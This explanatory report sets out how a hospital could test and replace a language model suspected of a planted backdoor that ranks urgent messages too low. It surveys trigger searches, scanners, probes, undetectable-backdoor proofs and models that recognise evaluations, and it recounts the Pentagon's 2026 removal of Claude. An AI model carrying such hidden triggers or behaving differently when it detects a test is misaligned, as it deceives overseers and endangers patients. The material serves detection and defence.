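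Gu and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in a detector of American street signs. A sticker on a stop sign acted as the trigger, making the network read it as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by less than 1%. Retraining the network on Swedish signs did not remove the fault, and it performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

An attacker who could choose the model's design could build one network to do the work, a second to detect the trigger, and a final stage to choose between their answers. Training on the altered examples puts all of these functions into the weights of the single network the customer ordered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a learned conditional instruction. Because the instruction is in the weights and not in program code, scanning the model's files for malware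 won't find it.

### What the operator knows

The right test depends on what the operator already knows:

| The operator knows | Suitable test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Add it to many messages and check R's answers | Permission to send R messages |
| The harm, but not the trigger | Look for that harm where S and R disagree, and search S for the trigger | Both models running, and S's weights for the search |
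| Neither | Search R's weights and internal activity for signs of any backdoor | R's weights |

The hospital fears that urgent messages will be ranked too low, but it doesn't know what triggers this. If it can find the trigger, R will be much easier to test.

Suppose investigators find that S ranks messages as routine whenever they contain a certain phrase. The hospital can then proceed as follows:

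1. Take 300 messages that doctors have ranked as urgent.
2. Make a copy of each with the phrase added and the medical content unchanged.
3. Run the originals and the copies through S. If S doesn't rank the copies lower, the investigators have the wrong phrase or only part of it.
4. Run both through R, and count the copies that R ranks lower than the doctors did.

If R makes no such error in 300 copies, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below 1%. If the highest failure rate the hospital will accept (η) is 0.1%, it needs 3,000 copies without such an error.

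The hospital should also try variations on the phrase. The Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that part of a planted trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Variations matter most if R is a repaired copy of S, since the repair may cover only the exact phrase.

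### Waiting for an unknown trigger

If the hospital doesn't know the trigger, it could run R on live messages and wait for one to turn up. Suppose the trigger occurs once in a million messages. The chance that n messages include at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

The chance of at least one occurrence reaches 95% at about 3 million messages, which comes from solving the 3/n rule for n. One occurrence may not be enough, because a single odd ranking looks like an ordinary mistake. A 95% chance of at least three occurrences takes about 6.3 million messages.

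| Test | Messages a day | Days to meet one trigger | Days to meet three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run on all traffic | 100,000 | 30 | 63 |
| Canary at 5% | 5,000 | 600 | 1,260 |

The 30-day figure is valid only if triggers arrive at random and at a steady rate. Someone who planted the trigger can wait until the tests are over and then send a hundred triggered messages in one afternoon, so 30 days without a triggered message are no evidence about the 31st. Accidental triggers can also be uneven. If S misjudges messages about heatstroke, a shadow run in January won't show it.

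Against someone who chooses the moment, the hospital needs a check that is running when the trigger arrives.

### N-variant systems

Computer security researchers built a check of this kind in 2006. Cox, Evans and colleagues, in *N-Variant Systems*, protected a web server by running two altered copies of it side by side. Their group at the University of Virginia included John Knight, who had shown twenty years earlier that separately written programs often fail together. This time the researchers did not hope that the versions would differ in useful ways. They made the differences themselves:

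1. One copy of the server may use only memory addresses that begin with 0, and the other only addresses that begin with 1.
2. A program sends every request to both copies. On normal requests they behave identically, because sensible programs don't depend on where their data sit in memory.
3. Some attacks have to name an exact memory address. Whatever address the attacker picks, it is invalid in one of the copies, and the operating system stops that copy.
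4. A monitor notices the difference, withholds the response and restarts both copies in a safe state.

This works even if the attacker knows exactly how the copies differ. The guarantee requires that the copies match on all normal inputs and that any input that compromises one visibly disturbs the other. It covers only attacks that specify an address directly. Detecting other kinds requires copies that differ in other ways.

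S and R are more like the systems that Cox and colleagues tried to improve on. One earlier project paired Microsoft's web server with the independently written Apache, and a third computer compared the status codes they returned. Another compared the pages, but two uncompromised servers don't produce identical pages, so its designers needed an algorithm to separate harmless differences from attacks. Cox and colleagues had the same problem with their first prototype, which ran the copies on separate machines. A page that included the time or the machine's address could set off a false alarm.

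### Using the suspect as an alarm

A message that triggers the fault should make the two models disagree, because the suspect model will rank it too low and the replacement, if it lacks the fault, will rank it correctly. The hospital doesn't have to know the trigger or guess when someone will use it, as long as both models see every message. Before the switch, the suspect model serves patients while the replacement runs in shadow. After the switch, the replacement can serve patients while the suspect model runs in shadow.

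Ordinary disagreements between S and R make the ones involving the trigger hard to find. In the replay example, one model was right and the other wrong on 6% of messages. If S and R disagree that often on live traffic, 3 million messages produce 180,000 disagreements, of which about three involve the trigger. Reading them all at one minute each would take 12 or 13 people working eight hours a day for a month.

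The hospital can shorten the list because it knows the direction of the suspected fault. The later figures in this table are assumptions, which the hospital would replace with its own counts:

| Disagreements that remain | Per day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 180,000 |
| S ranks the message lower than R does | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| R also ranks it "emergency" or "same day" | 600 | 18,000 |
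| Both models also repeat their rankings on three runs | 300 | 9,000 |

Reading 300 messages takes five hours a day. As in the earlier comparisons, doctors should start with messages that R ranks as emergencies and S ranks as routine, without seeing either ranking. If they read 300 randomly chosen disagreements a day instead, they would have only about a 14% chance of seeing any of the three triggered messages in a month.

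The filters could also hide the fault. The last one removes triggered messages if the backdoor works only some of the time, and the second removes all of them if the nurses are wrong about the direction. The hospital should therefore also read a small random sample of the discarded disagreements.

Doctors may agree with R on 100 of the 300 messages, and most of those will be ordinary mistakes by S. To find the unusual ones, the hospital can delete one detail at a time from each message and run the shortened versions through S. Running ten versions of each message three times takes 3,000 runs a day, or 3% of the normal workload. If the mistake is ordinary, S will often keep misjudging the symptoms whichever other detail is deleted. If deleting a detail unrelated to the symptoms makes S change its rating from "routine" to "emergency", that detail is probably part of the trigger.

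Deleting details one at a time from a triggered message also identifies triggers that require two conditions at once, because removing either condition turns the behaviour off. Adding details one at a time misses these triggers. Deletion can fail if the message contains the trigger twice or if part of the trigger is enough to cause the behaviour.

A comparison model more similar to S would reduce the work. If the supplier can prove that an earlier version of S predates the tampering, that version may disagree with S on only 1% of messages, or 30,000 in 3 million, instead of 180,000. The hospital could use this earlier version to look for the trigger even if it chooses a different model for R.

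### When to keep the suspect running

Running S after the switch is worth the effort while the hospital doesn't know the trigger. Finding the trigger would let the hospital test R directly, identify past patients whom S ranked too low, and warn other users of the model. Running S is also the only way to see how it responds to triggers that nobody has sent yet.

The risk depends on what S can access. A message sorter that only produces text can run on an isolated computer, with its output visible only to the reviewers. If S can send messages, change records or book appointments, the hospital has to remove those permissions first. If S runs on the supplier's computers, every comparison sends patients' messages to a company the hospital may no longer trust. In that case, replaying a small set of messages with the names removed is safer than continuing with live ones.

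The hospital should also set an end date. Someone who notices that the trigger no longer works will probably stop sending it, so the first weeks after the switch are likely to be the most informative.

### Searching a model for its trigger

An operator with a model's weights can search for the trigger without waiting for anyone to use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that does this without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

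1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples that contain the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in this text, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
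4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs, each with its own weight:

score = a × attention + b × unpredictability + c × likelihood of the usual answer

Attention measures how much a model uses one piece of text when it processes another. A trigger tends to work almost independently of the question that follows, so attention from the question to the trigger is low. The trigger also makes the answer more predictable and the model's usual answer less likely. All three effects lower the score, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

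Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence whenever a trigger appeared. It found working triggers in 36 and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. On six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, it succeeded five times. They compared it with two other tools. BAIT works only if the backdoor always produces the same text, and ICLScan needs to know the behaviour in advance. These are the shares of fixed-sentence backdoors that each tool detected:

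| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The result on the 13 clean models doesn't rule out a high false-alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, all 13 would still pass about 5% of the time. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the model's answers hardly changed for any of the fragments, so the scan can't distinguish a missed backdoor from a clean model.

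The fourth step is the main obstacle for the hospital, because it would need its own measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. The hospital could measure, for example, the share of urgent messages that the model labels as routine when a fragment is added. The score may also work less well, because changing one label alters the output much less than replacing a whole answer with a fixed sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker signs in the code-writing models than in those with fixed output.

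The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, so it may miss a trigger that depends on meaning and could be worded differently each time. An attacker could also train a model to react only to the exact trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that finds prompts resembling the trigger, but not the trigger itself. On a Llama model that misbehaved after a deployment marker, the method's top group of results included "you are now deployed". Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the behaviour. The hospital's nurses could still use such a result to decide which kinds of messages to investigate first.

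### How much a clean scan is worth

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that R has a backdoor, and that the scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as it did with fixed sentences. If the scanner finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining chance is:

(0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9) = 1.3%

But if R has a backdoor, it might be of a kind the scanner cannot find. If the hospital puts the chance of that at 50%, the scanner would miss 56% of possible backdoors, and the chance that R has a backdoor despite a clean scan would be 5.9%. A clean scan is useful, but how useful depends mostly on a guess about what the attacker did.

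A successful scan of S is more useful because it gives the hospital a trigger to test on R. The hospital can confirm the trigger by adding it to a few messages and checking that S ranks them lower.

### Probes on internal activity

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that weights these numbers to estimate whether something is present, such as an intention to misbehave. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained probes on sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a randomly chosen input that would set off misbehaviour had a more than 99% chance of getting a higher probe reading than a randomly chosen ordinary input.

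The probe could be trained on contrasting pairs of general prompts, without the trigger. But a probe can react to a trigger only when a message contains one, so it is better suited to monitoring live messages than to inspecting a model in advance.

Even an accurate probe raises too many false alarms by itself. Suppose it catches 95% of triggered messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The hospital would get 1,000 false alarms a day and one real trigger every ten days. If doctors read only messages that are both flagged by the probe and among the 300 daily disagreements, the list might shrink to three a day, or 90 a month, with nearly all the triggered messages still on it. The actual list would probably be longer, because an unusual message is more likely both to cause a false alarm and to make the models disagree.

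Such a probe needs access to S's activations while S runs, so the hospital would have to host the model or get the supplier's help. An attacker who knows how the probe works could also train the model so that the probe misses the backdoor, and a probe that works on one family of models may not work on another.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examines what happens inside a model after a trigger. The researchers used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German when a fixed sequence appeared. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler patterns called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but these did not always control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch, and activating some of them caused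 it without the trigger.

If the supplier offers a repaired copy of S, the copy may still switch behaviour even if the supplier has removed the feature that detects the trigger. The hospital should therefore judge the repair by what the copy does with triggered messages. The Inria researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their results don't show how often the same features would reveal an unknown trigger.

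### Comparing two models' internals

Searchers can also give two models the same message and subtract one set of activations from the other. If the models differ only in later training, the differences in activations should mostly reflect what that training added. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applies this to sleeper agents, using several kinds of sparse autoencoder to analyse the differences.

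The hospital could compare S with a clean earlier version, or with a repaired copy to see what the repair changed. It would need the weights of both models. The method is much harder to apply to models from unrelated suppliers, because the hundredth number in one model's list has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other's. The hospital can therefore learn less by comparing S's internals with those of a distantly related replacement.

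### Auditing exercises

Detection rates mean little unless the searchers could have failed. In an auditing exercise, one group plants hidden behaviours in some models and leaves others clean, and a second group tries to tell them apart. Microsoft's test of its scanner resembled such an exercise, but the same people planted most of the backdoors and designed the measures for recognising them.

The hospital could commission a stricter one before relying on an auditor's opinion of R:

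1. A contractor makes 20 isolated copies of R.
2. In ten copies, it plants a harmless behaviour that depends on a trigger, such as adding an unusual word to the note when a message mentions two particular things.
3. It gives the other ten the same amount of ordinary training, so that the auditors can't identify the altered copies by looking for any recent change.
4. The auditors examine all 20 with the access they will have in the real audit, without knowing how many contain a planted behaviour.
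5. The contractor reveals the answers, and everyone deletes the copies.

If the auditors find all ten planted behaviours, the hospital can be 95% confident only that they would miss less than about a quarter of similar ones. If they also clear all ten clean copies, it can be 95% confident only that they would wrongly flag less than about a quarter of such copies. The exercise also tests the auditors only on behaviours the contractor thought to plant. These should include some triggered by meaning, since auditors who find ten fixed phrases may have no way to find anything else.

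This takes weeks and requires R's weights. A hospital that uses a closed model would have to ask the supplier to run the exercise with independent auditors.

### Backdoors that no search can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by searching. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain cases under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

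Their first construction works with any model. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Having a clean copy of the model for comparison wouldn't help, and neither would seeing some signed inputs, because they don't enable anyone to create new ones.

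This proof covers testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. It rules out finding such a backdoor with test messages the hospital makes up, however many it tries. Disagreement monitoring can still work, because the attacker has to send a triggered message to use the backdoor, and R receives the same message that S answers wrongly.

The second construction stays undetectable even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest company trains the network correctly but chooses the random numbers used in training to suit itself. Telling the result from an honestly trained network would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program.

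Later papers examine how widely this result applies. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second construction covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, which excludes today's language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models, but relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers a construction for deeper networks. It also notes that Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine whether someone without the key could fool the model just as well, in which case the key would give little advantage.

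*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows a limit on data poisoning by attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. To plant a backdoor, these attackers need the labels to teach the model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule about as accurately. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

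Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem. But the defender needs examples of triggered messages. The hospital has a handful, and monitoring would add about three a month, whereas an attacker may have used hundreds.

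The two results apply to different attackers. If an outsider slipped poisoned examples into S's training data, enough triggered messages would let the hospital reconstruct the rule. If the supplier is dishonest, it can also control the random numbers or edit the weights, so Kaneko's result gives no protection.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them. This would defeat their second construction, but the proof takes much more computing than the training itself. The approach also suits only customers who know exactly what training they want, unlike a hospital that relies on the supplier's expertise.

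They also considered adding random noise to each input to disrupt a hidden signature. For this to work, the operator has to know roughly how large the attacker's change is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make a larger change. The nearest equivalent for messages would be having another model reword them before R reads them. This could break a trigger that depends on exact words, but not one that depends on meaning. A careless rewording could also leave out a symptom.

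*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes ways to remove backdoors without detecting them. One idea behind them is to calculate an answer from the model's responses to other, randomly chosen inputs. Suppose a model should multiply numbers by three but has a backdoor at 5. To find the answer for 5 without entering 5 itself, we pick a random number, say 11, and run the model on 16 (5 + 11) and 11. It returns 48 and 33, and the difference is the correct answer, 15.

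The method works only if the right answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Nobody can work out the urgency of one patient's message by subtracting the urgency of another's, so the hospital can't use the method for the ranking itself.

### Models that recognise tests

All these tests assume that R behaves the same way under examination as in service, but recent models often notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence of this in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

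*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. Considering the possibility does not prove that a model changed its behaviour. But a sleeper agent that can recognise a test needs no other trigger, because it can behave well whenever it is tested and badly in service.

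Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed records of the company's automated audits. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The company gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Without that information, an operator can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

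More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as a research assistant at an AI company, and measured how well the models could tell evaluation from real use. AISI reports that models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often with its tool for simulating a coding agent's working environment than with the existing tool it was built on.

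The message sorter is easier to test than a coding agent because it receives one message at a time with a fixed prompt. The hospital can make a test message look exactly like a live one by using real messages, the usual record format and the ordinary route through the portal. It can take messages that doctors have already ranked, add them to live traffic, and compare R's error rate on them with its error rate on the same messages in an open test. A clear gap would be a reason to reject R, even if its error rate in the open test was within the margin.

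The date is harder to disguise. Hubinger and colleagues trained sleeper agents that changed their behaviour when the prompt gave a different year. A shadow run on today's messages cannot show what a model will do next year. The hospital should therefore replay some messages with the dates in the prompt and the medical record moved forward by one, two and five years. Changing the dates consistently takes care, because a record that gives two different years would look like a test.

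## From 2019: removing a distrusted supplier from a running service

A replacement that passes its tests still needs approval, connections to other software, and staff who know how to use it. The US government has had to deal with all three while removing suppliers it no longer trusted from services it could not stop.

### Huawei and ZTE

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 created a programme that pays smaller American telephone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that the government considers a security risk. The equipment carried calls, including emergency calls, so the companies could keep it running while they installed its replacement. Each company had one year from its first payment to finish. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, could grant six-month extensions.

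In 2020 the FCC estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion. By 2022, after Congress had opened the programme to larger companies, approved costs had reached $4.98 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could pay about 40 cents for each approved dollar. Many companies asked for more time. In May 2024 the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned Congress that some rural carriers might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion that December, nearly five years after the Act became law.

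The programme protected service by leaving suspect equipment in place for years. It also had an advantage that the hospital lacks, because telephone equipment follows published standards and a customer's phone works with equipment from either manufacturer. No comparable standard specifies how a language model should rank a message about chest pain.

### How the Pentagon came to remove Claude

The Pentagon began removing Anthropic's Claude in 2026. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude had been cleared for classified work since late 2024 and, until shortly before the removal, was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff used it to search and summarise intelligence. It was also built into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

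Anthropic's terms prohibited use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

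On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). Ten days earlier, a senior Pentagon official had told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

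Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which meant by September 2.

The plan depended on help from the supplier being removed. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) says the six months were for Anthropic to hand its work over to another provider. Amodei also wanted a "smooth transition", so that troops would not lose important tools during combat (Fortune, 2026). A hospital that suspected its supplier of sabotage could not count on such help.

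### The dispute and the lawsuits

The dispute was over terms of use, not a suspected trigger. The Pentagon held that the law and the military should determine how the model is used, and that a supplier should not insert itself into the chain of command. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. Amodei added that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and did not involve the company in operational decisions.

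The case is therefore useful evidence about keeping a service running during a replacement, but almost none about detecting a hidden behaviour, because nobody had to show that the new models lacked a fault that Claude was thought to have.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Lin doubted the security concerns were sincere, partly because the government was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly among the users.

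The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This concern comes closest to the hospital's problem because it is about how a model might behave at a critical moment, but it arose from restrictions that Anthropic had stated openly.

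On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out.

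### What happened during the six months

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that the models themselves are simple to swap. But in mid-March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other products.

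Some work slowed immediately. Air Force Times reported the same month that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large data sets, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel. This fallback kept some work going, but nobody seems to have chosen it in advance or measured how much work it could handle.

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. A certification begun in March 2026 would then finish between March and September 2027, long after the deadline. The Pentagon reported most of the move complete within about six months, so either it shortened the approvals or the estimate did not apply to most of its systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls the migration "fast-tracked". An outsider can't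 tell whether officials removed needless delays or useful checks.

Many staff did not want to give up Claude, and some delayed replacing it because they were still using it to build automated workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a new supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly.

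The hospital should expect the same reluctance. Nurses who find S useful may see no reason to give it up. Telling them to stop may not be enough, so the hospital should also cancel the passwords and access keys that let its software reach S.

### The trial by experienced users

The Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March, three days after the designation. Bloomberg reported on May 21 that the tests were meant to find out which models 25 of the department's "power users" favoured. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays that report, which does not name a winner.

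Experienced users are a sensible choice because they know the work and can notice missing functions that a benchmark would not cover. But 25 people are enough to establish only a strong preference. If each chose between two models, at least 18 would have to pick the same one for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Users' preferences also don't measure accuracy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In March, an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Both reports could be true, because a fast model can be inconsistent and the models may have improved between March and September. Neither report shows how many questions the replacements got wrong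 that the old model had got right. Users also seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update, which is a reason to have doctors judge R's answers blind as well as asking nurses which model they prefer.

### When is a removal finished?

By July, the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1 (TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026)). The Pentagon as a whole missed its own deadline. On September 10, Michael said "about 90%" of the move was complete, all Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

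The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, writes that several of the BBC's sources said the military used Claude until early October in its main intelligence and data systems, including for operations against Iran. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay in removing Claude to the number of systems that contained it.

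This is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement about Maven. Palantir may have switched Maven's main functions while some users or connected programs kept using Claude. The officials may also have been counting contracts or systems, while the BBC's sources were describing daily work. We can't tell from the public statements which account is right.

Michael's 90% is similarly weak because he did not say what he was counting. Suppose the hospital had ten programs that used S, and nine have switched to R. If the tenth is the message portal, S could still be handling almost all the traffic.

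The hospital should instead count the requests that reach S each day and trace each one to the program that sent it. When the count reaches zero, it should block S completely and watch for failures, with the fallback ready and staff on hand. Some programs may run only at the end of a month or when another program fails, so the block has to last longer than a few days without failures.

A long removal also prolongs the risk. The hospital receives 18 million messages in 180 days, so if one in a million contains the trigger, S would receive about 18 messages with the trigger before the deadline. Announcing the date publicly could make this worse, because someone who planted the trigger would know how long they had left to use it. The Pentagon's timetable made sense for a disagreement over terms, but it would be too slow for a hospital with evidence of tampering.

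### What had to be replaced besides the model

Most of the delay came from things that had accumulated around Claude:

| Part of the service | At the Pentagon | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflows | Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven | The prompt that defines the four levels, and the programs that read them |
| Agents | Developers expected to lose agents that sifted large amounts of data | Any agent that books appointments or routes messages |
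| Approvals | A replacement needed security reviews before joining a classified network | Reviews by privacy, security and clinical safety staff |
| Users' knowledge | Staff had learned which outputs needed a second look | Nurses know which of S's rankings to doubt |
| Use by contractors | Defence firms had to report how far they relied on Anthropic | The portal's supplier may use S in other functions |

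Verint could reuse its old prompt, but it was moving only one system. Maven had many prompts and workflows, built with Claude Code. Each prompt or workflow needs its own test, because a small change in one output can break the next step. The hospital can shorten this work by keeping a list of every prompt, with its purpose, the programs that read its output, and a set of test messages with correct answers.

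The hospital should save that information outside the supplier's product. If an agent exists only as settings on the supplier's platform, the hospital will lose it along with the model. A written description of the agent's task, permissions and tests would let engineers rebuild it for another model.

Approvals take time even for ordinary software. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take many months. At the time, Claude mostly worked like a chatbot rather than an independent agent, and it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. A model with more permissions would probably be harder to replace, since reviewers would have to examine what it could do as well as what it could read.

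Kahn also worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on machines. In the first weeks, staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The hospital's nurses would have the same problem with R's newly wrong answers. The most experienced users may be most at risk, because they have built the most around the old model and know its behavior best.

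A good model cannot make up for missing connections to other systems. One official told Vincent that Claude, used at home, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. GenAI.mil users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the difference in time doesn't show that the government's models were worse. If the hospital's nurses work more slowly with R, the hospital should check whether R still has access to the medical record before concluding that R is a worse model.

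### Dependence on one supplier

Michael said that, whatever one's view of the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. The Pentagon now plans to use several models.

A second supplier helps only if the operator can switch to it quickly, which requires prompts, approvals and connections as well as a signed contract. The hospital could have a second model continuously rank 5% of its messages. That would keep the connections working and give nurses regular experience of the model's errors, but the hospital would have to test every change to the prompt or the portal on both models.

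Having two suppliers protects better against a sudden withdrawal than against shared errors like those in Wong's triage experiment. The hospital also has to check which AI model each supplier uses, since two software companies may rely on the same one.

### A withdrawal without notice

The Pentagon had six months to replace Claude, but customers of Anthropic's two most advanced models had no transition period when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models on June 12, 2026. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the company responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The models returned on July 1, nineteen days later.

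The suspension did not cover Anthropic's other models, so customers could switch to one of those or to another company's. Someone who used Fable 5 to write programs might have lost only some speed or quality, but a hospital would have had to use a model it might never have tested with its own prompt.

The best stopgap depends on how much the operator has to give up:

| Removal | Notice | What had to go | What could keep the service running |
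|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | At least a year from the first payment | All the listed equipment | The old equipment, until its replacement was ready |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Up to 180 days | All of the supplier's products | Claude itself, and then other suppliers' models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Two models | The supplier's other models, or another supplier's |

An older model from the same supplier is usually the easiest stopgap to install, but it would have been useless to the Pentagon after the deadline. It may also share S's fault. The hospital therefore needs a stopgap from another supplier, and its fallback in case neither model is available. Reading every message by hand for nineteen days would take about 3,950 eight-hour shifts.

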